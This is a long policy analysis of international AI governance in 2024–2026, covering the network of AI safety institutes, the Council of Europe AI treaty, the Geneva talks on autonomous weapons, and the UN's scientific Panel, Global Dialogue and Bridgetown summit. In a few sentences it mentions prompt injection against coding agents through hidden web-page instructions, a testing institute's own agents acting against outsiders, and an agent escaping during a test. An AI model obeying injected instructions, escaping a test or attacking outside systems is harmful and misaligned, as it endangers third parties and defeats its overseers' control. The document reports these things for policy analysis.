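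Canada's institute has proposed a more open rule for the network. Testers would publish their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as working jailbreaks or test data on biological weapons. All ten members could then learn that a model is dangerous and how confident the testers are, without learning how to misuse it. That would be enough for most governments to warn hospitals and power companies, although their cyber agencies would need more detail to fix particular flaws.

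The warning needs to arrive quickly. In the summer of 2026 the British institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a classified test in Washington reveals a new ability, other countries may have about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model that has it. If a summary of the test took five months to clear, they would have little time left.

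### China, South-East Asia and tiers of membership

China is the most important country outside the network. It has no single state institute like Britain's. Its closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which universities, research institutes and other Chinese organisations launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. The association seems mainly to give Chinese experts a common voice abroad, and other governments can't assume it has access to Chinese companies' unreleased models.

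Foreign institutes can test Chinese models even though China is not in the network, but they normally have to wait until the developer releases them. In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. Any official exchange between the United States and China on how to test models would have to go through their direct talks.

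Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes and access to all shared resources. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is at an early stage, could join working groups and use some of the resources. Observers, such as companies, universities and international organisations, would contribute to particular projects. The associate tier could also include countries that do serious safety work but are not fully trusted by the core members. They proposed admitting individual Chinese scientists, university centres or research organisations as associates or observers, but not the Chinese government.

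This would be a reasonable way to work on shared vocabulary and methods, which reveal little about any one model. It might not satisfy Beijing, because Kenya would have a vote while China's experts could only observe, and it would not address the problem of secret results. As of July 2026, the network had not adopted such tiers and still listed the same ten members, which did not include India, the host of that year's AI summit.

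South-East Asia is building a regional body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which the leaders of ASEAN, the region's association of states, backed in October 2025 under Malaysia's chairmanship. Most ASEAN countries could not easily afford a full testing institute, so sharing research and training makes sense for them. Singapore is the only ASEAN country that also belongs to the international network, and it could pass methods between the two. It has already led joint tests that included Malay. *Safer together*, a 2024 article from the research organisation The Future Society, recommended that the international network work with ASEAN and the African Union. It presented the EU's membership as a model for regions that want to be represented without an institute in every country.

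### A technical lead that depends on politics

On model testing, the network has a stronger claim to lead than any other existing forum. Its members include the government of the country with the most frontier developers and the institute behind the Zero Energy results. Ten similar agencies can also work faster than a formal standards committee. The members completed their first guidance about seven months after the San Diego meeting, while a text in the joint ISO and IEC committee can take three years. *Safer together* adds that if the institutes recognised each other's tests, a developer could have its model examined just once. That would save money and give companies a practical reason to cooperate. It would work only if the institutes trusted each other's methods, and the joint exercises were a first attempt to build that trust.

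The same article warned that political shifts or diplomatic tensions could make institutes stop working together. The American record since then partly supports this warning. The US institute helped lead the first joint exercise in November 2024, but after the change of administration it took part in neither of the next two. The United States remained a member, however, and its cooperation with Britain on Kimi K3 suggests that the technical relationship has survived. But CAISI now has a weaker position at home than the NSA, which decides which models count as dangerous, and other countries' testers cannot easily visit or question the NSA.

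Britain's position is less secure than its results suggest because the models it most needs to test belong to American companies. Another order like the one that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models in June could shut out British testers as well. A written agreement exempting allied institutes from such orders would protect the network better than another best practice document. The British government has instead signed further partnerships, with Australia's institute in May and with Germany in June. These spread expertise but cannot replace access to American models.

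The choice of coordinator matters less, although *Safer together* sets out the trade-offs well. A secretariat that stays in one country provides continuity but may look biased. One that rotates shares influence but loses experience with every move, and one inside the OECD or the UN would gain legitimacy but be slower and less focused on frontier risks. With Britain as coordinator, the network is closest to having a fixed secretariat. This is probably best for technical guidance, because the British institute has the staff to write it.

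The network would need more than a coordinator to handle urgent warnings. *Safer together* proposed protocols for emergency communication between institutes, but the network's published work since then deals with the quality of tests. In August 2026, the British institute informed the public through a report on its website that its own agents had acted against outsiders. If a government's hospitals had been among the targets, it would have needed a direct warning much earlier.

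## From 2024: the Council of Europe treaty and the talks on military AI

Treaties are harder to abandon than voluntary testing agreements with companies or arrangements between governments to share results, and two forums have tried to write them for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a general AI treaty for signature in September 2024. In Geneva, the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons have spent more than ten years discussing weapons that select their own targets. Governments discuss other military uses of AI at a separate series of summits, which have produced only non-binding agreements.

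### The Framework Convention

The treaty, usually called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, requires its parties to make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to decommissioning. Under the published text (Council of Europe, 2024), parties must make sure that records exist on systems that could significantly affect people's rights, and that the people affected can challenge decisions and complain to a competent authority. They must also have a process for assessing and reducing risks, with testing before first use where appropriate, and consider whether to ban some uses. Within two years of joining, each party must report on what it has done.

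Under the treaty, if a city refuses someone a housing benefit on the advice of an AI system, that person should receive enough information to contest the refusal. This protection is valuable, but it has little to do with stolen models or cyberattacks.

The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists declarations that already differ. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, so the treaty could place quite different requirements on developers in different countries.

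The database lists 21 signatories: the EU, 15 Council of Europe members (including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine), Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Signing only expresses an intention to join. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May.

The treaty was therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect just over three months after the last of these. The EU is not a member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so those three would have to come from countries such as Norway or the United Kingdom. Even if all the missing ratifications had arrived in early December 2026, the treaty would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but the current administration opposes new oversight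 of AI and seems unlikely to ratify. China has not signed.

### What the treaty leaves out

Article 3 exempts defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It also lets each government choose whether to apply the treaty to national security. A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention to activities" in the life of an AI system that are "related to the protection of its national security interests", though those activities should still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

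The treaty does not cover an army's targeting software, even if its government wants it to. If an intelligence agency uses AI to sort intercepted messages, its government may apply the treaty but does not have to. The negotiators had little room to include defence, because the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes the subject from the organisation's work.

Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For frontier AI, this may matter as much as the defence exemption, because a thief can copy a model's weights months before its release and an agent can escape during a test. If an agent broke into a hospital's network from a laboratory, the treaty would probably cover the test, but the harm would already have happened.

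The treaty still covers some security risks. Parties have to address risks to human rights from private companies' systems, and a released model that helped a novice make a pathogen would endanger people's lives. But the treaty sets no thresholds for dangerous abilities, creates no incident channel and gives nobody the right to inspect a developer. A government could cite the treaty to support action on frontier risks, but it could probably also comply while doing little.

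### How the weapons convention works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is a framework to which states add a protocol for each type of weapon. It has 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, but a protocol binds only the states that join it. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons, before anyone had used them in war, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. The most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003.

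The parties set up an expert group on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and all parties can take part. Like the G20, it works by consensus, so each party has a veto. UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, records that in 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This allowed the group to discuss what rules should contain while its members still disagreed about whether the rules should be binding.

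The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft after each round of talks. Support for using the draft as a basis for negotiations grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but the chair conceded in March that governments would realistically miss that date (Al-Monitor, 2026).

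### The text of September 2026

The group's report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This description does not cover a weapon if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time.

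In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari finds the wording broad and unclear. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", but the final text only requires them to operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, software elsewhere may classify it, and a drone from a third unit may attack. The machines that make up the weapon may therefore differ from one attack to the next. Sari warns that equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need a legal review because it could feed data into an attack. Governments will have to settle which equipment counts as part of a weapon before they can apply the rules or check that others follow them.

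The description may also be too narrow for AI security. If software proposes hundreds of targets a day and an officer approves each within seconds, a person has still chosen the target and the time. The text would probably not cover the system, even though the officer may have no real chance to check the software's work. These talks also don't cover cyberattacks or AI advice on using nuclear weapons.

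For weapons that qualify, the report calls for responsible human command, limits on target types and on the duration and area of an operation, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. It also calls for measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily, and states that people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

The main omissions are outright bans. The July 2026 draft report still prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called this provision essential in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The final text omitted this ban despite wide support for it, according to the ICRC's later account in the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

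The negotiators had already dropped a rule that would have confined autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC justified such a rule with the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while they are on board, but it could be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, because a machine may fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering.

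Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it did not reflect all the group's progress. That is fair, because a text that mostly restates existing law can still give negotiators shared definitions.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. The rival plans differed on timing as well as legal force:

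| Plan | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted by the conference | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

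The United States argued that states could update a non-binding instrument as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about updating is reasonable, but the American timetable undercuts the argument about speed, because the seven countries wanted a draft treaty ready two years before the United States expected a first version of its voluntary text.

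*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate weakened during the week. At first, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft was a mandate to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but the instrument no longer had to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the prohibitions had been removed and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

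The meeting was closed and the official record does not name the states that objected, so this account depends partly on what delegates told Løvold. But it fits the public positions. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia raised procedural objections and considered existing law sufficient, while the United States favoured voluntary norms.

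Russia had also blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted one or agreed on rules of procedure. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes similar tactics at earlier meetings, where states refused to confirm the rules or kept observers out. The report also notes that it seemed difficult to find anyone willing to chair the conference.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The claim has some merit, because the expert group used to collect elements and now has to write a complete instrument. It will meet for ten days a year, each year's session will cost an estimated $348,700, and the convention's small support unit will gain one full-time employee. But the group must recommend by consensus whether the instrument should be binding, so the states that prevented a treaty mandate in November can prevent that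 recommendation in 2028.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single government can block its non-binding resolutions. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it passed another by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States supported both but joined the opponents in 2025.

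On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

The figure of 163 overstates support for a treaty, because "an instrument" may also be voluntary. During the review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. They could start negotiations through the General Assembly or among themselves, where Russia and the United States would have no veto.

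The Japanese report sets out the main objection, that a treaty without the leading military powers would bind Japan if it joined, but not its neighbours China, Russia and North Korea. Supporters could reply that such a treaty might still set a standard and put pressure on arms manufacturers. But countries that fear a neighbour can abandon even an established ban. Several European countries left the treaty against landmines, citing threats from Russia. A separate treaty would be worth more to a country if its likely opponents also joined.

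### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a broader forum in 2023, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits address intelligence, planning and decision support as well as weapons, so they include the software that the Geneva text probably does not cover.

| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
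| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 of 96 attending | Endorsed | Attended but did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague text mainly recognised the risks and called for responsible use, which was general enough for both the United States and China to endorse. The Seoul text went further, calling for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and for efforts to stop AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. China did not endorse it. By the Spanish summit, the United States had a new administration, and the share of attending states that endorsed the text had fallen from nearly two-thirds to about two-fifths.

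More specific wording is probably only part of the explanation. A government that limits its own forces may fear that a rival will not do the same, and without verification it has no way to find out. The summits' soft law does not solve that problem, though endorsing states can still use it to train officers and write their own rules.

The United States also led a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched at the Hague summit and revised later in 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states promised to review the legality of their systems, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch the systems off. The revision dropped the first version's call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The declaration is useful among allies who want to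 operate together, but it does less to reassure an opponent, who has no right to see the tests.

In December 2024 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in general, by 159 votes to 2, with five abstentions. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views. None of these texts provides a direct line between governments for emergencies such as one navy's drone firing on another navy's ship. Their rules might make such an accident less likely, but the two governments would need another channel to stop it from escalating.

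### Breadth, legal force and security

No international text on AI yet combines wide membership, binding force and real coverage of security risks. The Framework Convention will be binding, but it has one ratification and excludes defence. The General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons have the broadest support and directly address a military danger, but they are not binding. Nearly all the important military powers belong to the CCW and could adopt a binding protocol there, but after a decade their expert group has agreed only on a non-binding set of elements.

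The EU's AI Act comes closer in that it is binding and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage serious risks, including misuse and loss of control. But it applies in only 27 countries, plus a few neighbours that may adopt it, and it too exempts military and national security uses. The United States and China both backed the Bletchley Declaration, which named similar dangers but created no duties.

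The blinding laser protocol, though not about AI, is an exception. It is a binding weapons treaty with 111 parties, and it came from the same convention under the same consensus rule, so consensus does not make a treaty impossible. But the ban covered one narrow type of weapon that armies had not yet come to rely on, so governments gave up little. Autonomous weapons include a much wider range of equipment, and some armed forces already use AI in choosing targets.

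A binding agreement on AI security would have a better chance if it began by banning a similarly narrow act that the main powers did not want the option of doing themselves. Launching nuclear weapons without human control is one candidate, because an accidental launch would threaten the country that made it as well as its enemy. Limits on frontier models would be much harder to agree on, since they would restrict a technology that both the United States and China consider important to their economies and armed forces. The UN Security Council can bind every member state without ratification, but either country could veto its decision.

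## From 2024: the UN Panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where no government has a veto, created two bodies for AI. The Panel assesses the science, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) brings governments together once a year to discuss how to respond. Every UN member can take part in the Dialogue, including many countries that have never been invited to join a smaller group of states. But neither body can examine an unreleased model or write binding rules, and both are limited to non-military AI.

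### From an advisory body to resolution 79/325

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in October 2023. Carnegie Endowment (2023) lists the appointment among several moves in the days around the Bletchley summit, along with the G7's code of conduct and a US executive order. The body's 39 members published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. They proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, and a small AI office inside the UN. They also considered an international agency that could monitor and enforce rules, but did not recommend one at that stage.

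Governments took up the first two ideas in the same month. At the UN's Summit of the Future, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology whose commitments included the Panel (Onmanorama, 2026) and the Dialogue. They took another 11 months to agree on the terms. The Assembly adopted these as resolution 79/325 in August 2025, and its president launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) notes that the resolution passed by consensus, so the United States did not block it.

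| | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, each in a personal capacity | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| What it may do | Publish a yearly assessment and shorter thematic briefs | Meet for up to two days a year to compare approaches and discuss cooperation |
| What it may not do | Prescribe policy or assess military AI | Discuss military AI |
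| How long it lasts | Three years | Sessions in 2026 and 2027 |

The Dialogue's subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights, open-source development and the compatibility of national rules (Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The United Nations presents it as a way to make AI governance reflect every country's priorities, not just those of the most technologically advanced.

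The military exclusion applies to both bodies. The Panel interprets it broadly, treating the misuse of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate wherever the military is involved. It can therefore assess whether a chatbot would help a terrorist grow a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army do so. The exclusion probably made consensus easier, because the military powers did not have to discuss their weapons with other countries. But it is hard to apply in cyber security, because a criminal gang and a military unit can exploit the same flaw.

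### Choosing 40 experts

More than 2,600 people from about 140 countries were candidates for the Panel. Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members come from 37 countries in all five UN regions. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and Russia, Iran and Israel have one each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

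By then the United States had turned against the project. It called for a vote on the appointments and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. In a forum that works by consensus, the American objection would have stopped the Panel. Two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still took their seats on it.

Ressa told reporters on 1 July that the members had never worked together before and had written their preliminary report in about six weeks, according to a United Nations transcript of the launch. She described the text as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to agree on it, and the most disputed findings needed the most evidence. As this process would suggest, the report is cautious on most subjects.

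### What the Panel found

Much of the security evidence is about hacking. On CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software, the best models succeeded 83% of the time in 2026, up from 23% a year earlier. Mozilla used to fix 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser. In April 2026, with help from Anthropic's Mythos, it fixed 423. Mythos also turned published flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into reliable ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine.

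AI systems are also targets. The Panel cites attacks on widely used coding agents that succeeded up to 84% of the time. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page that the agent reads.

The Panel was more reserved about biological weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to develop dangerous agents, but the members found that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. This finding is useful to a minister who hears confident claims from both sides.

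The Panel pays more attention than most other forums to countries that use AI but don't develop it. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards designed in California may miss a scam built around East African mobile money. With an open-weight model, a government in one of these countries can keep its data at home and nobody can cut off its access, but anyone can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model.

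The members say governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting now means relying on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence may mean acting too late. The report illustrates the problem, because its data stop in May 2026, well before the British institute's Zero Energy results. The Panel plans to fill such gaps with thematic briefs. One on capacity-building came out on 22 November, but the other subjects the Panel has announced, such as child safety and the environment, have little to do with frontier security.

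### Evidence without recommendations

At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. The question was timely because the US government had, the night before, restored access to the two Anthropic models it had restricted in June. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it did not prescribe anything.

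Avoiding recommendations makes sense for a panel whose members include Americans, Chinese and Russians, because a government that dislikes a recommendation can use it as an excuse to reject the science behind it. The lack of recommendations is hardest on governments with few experts of their own. A ministry with two people working on AI may accept all the findings and still not know how to act on them.

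The Panel also doesn't fully follow its own rule. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between frontier developers, governments and scientists, and it says guardrails are needed to stop people using general chatbots for medical diagnosis. Many readers would agree with both points, but sceptics can easily criticise a UN panel for finding a UN platform promising.

A week after the launch, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report does not establish its independence. Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, so the criticism was not simply hostility to the idea.

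Members of the Panel do not represent their governments, and they had full discretion over the content. Guterres left the launch before the questions began, out of respect for the Panel's independence. UN News (2026) calls the Panel the first global, "fully independent" scientific body on AI, but these protections mainly concern independence from governments and from the UN itself.

Independence from companies is harder to show. Some members have worked for AI developers, including Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Silvio Savarese at Salesforce and Jian Wang at Alibaba. Excluding such people would leave the Panel knowing less about the technology, so it would be better to publish their interests in full. The Panel's reliance on companies for evidence is a more difficult problem. Much of what it reports about Anthropic's Mythos model comes from Anthropic, because the Panel has no right to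 examine a model itself. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in a United Nations release that the report's findings were "independently verified". That claim is too strong, because the report reviews other people's research.

The Panel also relies on the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. Tanner and colleagues write that experts at a July meeting saw the forums converging on a shared list of risks, partly because of these two reports. Some of that agreement reflects common sources and a common chair, so a government should not treat the two reports as independent confirmation.

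### The Geneva session

The Dialogue's first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked highly.

A government without data centres or AI researchers understandably has different priorities from a researcher who studies dangerous models. It has no frontier developer to regulate, and its voters will ask when AI will benefit their clinics and schools. Because of the ranking, the organisers had to make safety just one of four themes, alongside the opportunities of AI, the gaps between countries, and human rights and oversight.

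Accounts of the attendance differ. CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, with over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. On either count, about five in six UN members came. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. If that is right, the two-day Dialogue included 111 countries that seven years of clubs and summits had not.

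The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Commission's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres told delegates not to let the world "vibe-code" its future, using a programmers' term for accepting whatever an AI writes. He also proposed a pledge on child safety and repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue cannot discuss them.

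A legal analysis on EJIL: Talk! compared the written statements and found little common ground on principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan's. The analysis also found very little in the statements on which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. It considered universal access to AI the theme most likely to produce commitments. That may well be right, and a focus on access would suit most of the participating governments, but it would leave the harder security questions to other forums.

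### From a summary to "common understandings"

The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas where views were starting to converge. The first two, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who can develop and govern it. Child protection was another recurring theme. The co-chairs acknowledged that governments still disagree on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

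The second session is scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a more demanding job than their predecessors. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas". The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

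López and Tammsaar could describe a disagreement without resolving it, but their successors need a text that the United States, China and some 190 other governments can all accept. Such texts tend to become vague, and the Center on International Cooperation sees this pull towards the lowest common denominator as the Dialogue's central difficulty. One way to limit the vagueness would be to choose a narrow subject, such as what a country should tell others after a serious AI incident. Agreement on that would be more useful than another paragraph on trustworthy AI.

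The New York session is also the last under the Dialogue's current mandate, while the Panel's term runs until early 2029. Unless the Assembly extends the Dialogue, the Panel will keep writing assessments after the meetings they are meant to inform have ended.

### The ITU and UNESCO

Two UN agencies were working on AI long before the Panel. One is the ITU, whose standards work has a large government membership and which also runs the AI for Good summit. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that Resolution 79/325 placed the first Dialogue alongside the summit. The 2026 summit opened in Geneva on the Dialogue's second day, and its programme covered the security of AI agents, testing, deepfakes and energy use. A Chinese government research academy launched an initiative there to pool methods and resources for testing models.

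The ITU also started an AI for Good Global Commission in July, with about 44 members, including the leaders of Rwanda, Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Few other UN bodies have this sort of access to the companies that build and supply frontier AI. But the commission chose to prioritize internet access for the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, a worthy cause and a natural one for a telecommunications agency. The executives will therefore mostly discuss that rather than the theft of model weights, which they are best placed to discuss.

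UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has concentrated on ethics. In 2021, its 193 members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The agency has since helped governments assess whether their laws and institutions are ready for AI. The Recommendation is non-binding and has very wide support, but it barely addresses frontier risks. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

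### Bridgetown, November 2026

Security moved up the UN's agenda in the autumn. At the Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. When the Security Council took up frontier AI that week, Guterres warned that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)).

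The UN and Barbados then held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, with military AI again off the agenda. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported beforehand that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts would attend.

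At the summit, Guterres asked governments for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what it should contain: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these measures. Guterres wants governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries would also share information about serious incidents and near misses.

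The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is less ambitious. It urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also suggested regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. They backed an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister saw this as support for an earlier call by Finland and Norway.

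None of this has formal standing. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome, and the General Assembly has not yet asked anyone to write the framework. Gill said "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems.

That modest version is achievable, partly because others have already written some of it. The network of safety institutes has guidance on testing, and the OECD has definitions of incidents and a common reporting format. A UN framework could adapt these texts and offer them to the countries that had no part in drafting them. Independent oversight of advanced models would be harder to achieve. It would require examining the models, and the only governments with much experience of that belong to a ten-member network that depends on the companies' consent.

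The proposal also comes at a difficult time. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, five weeks after making it, and his successor may have other priorities. The May session of the Dialogue is an obvious place to continue, but its co-chairs already have a text to negotiate. If governments start early in 2027, they could approve an outline at the review of the Global Digital Compact in September, two months before the end of the year that Guterres allowed.

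The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, made the best argument for the framework. She said that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Gill's figures support her argument, since high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents and low-income countries have six. On this view, the governments that ranked capacity-building first in Geneva were also asking for safety, or at least for the staff it requires.

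Mottley also wanted small states to buy a foreign model only if they get a "kill switch" that can cut it off in an emergency. Barbados alone could hardly impose this condition on OpenAI or Google, but a hundred countries might if they all put the same clause in their contracts.

### What a universal forum can and cannot do

Universal membership matters most when the aim is for everyone to use the same information or rules. An assessment by scientists from 37 countries is harder for a government to dismiss as Western or Chinese propaganda. A definition of a serious incident is more useful if 193 governments apply it than if ten do, and countries that helped to write a rule have less reason to resent it.

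This breadth makes the UN slow. Governments promised the Dialogue in September 2024 and held its first session 22 months later, a long wait given the pace of progress the Panel describes. The Assembly does not need consensus to act, as the vote on the Panel's members showed. It could adopt a risk framework sooner by majority, though perhaps without the support of the country where most frontier developers are based.

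The UN's lack of technical capacity may be a bigger problem. It has no laboratory for testing frontier models, and its Panel works from published research and whatever developers disclose. Building a testing team would take money, which the UN is short of. At the Panel's launch, Guterres complained that members do not always pay their contributions in full or on time, and that until the previous day the rules had required the UN to return "unspent" funds it had never received.

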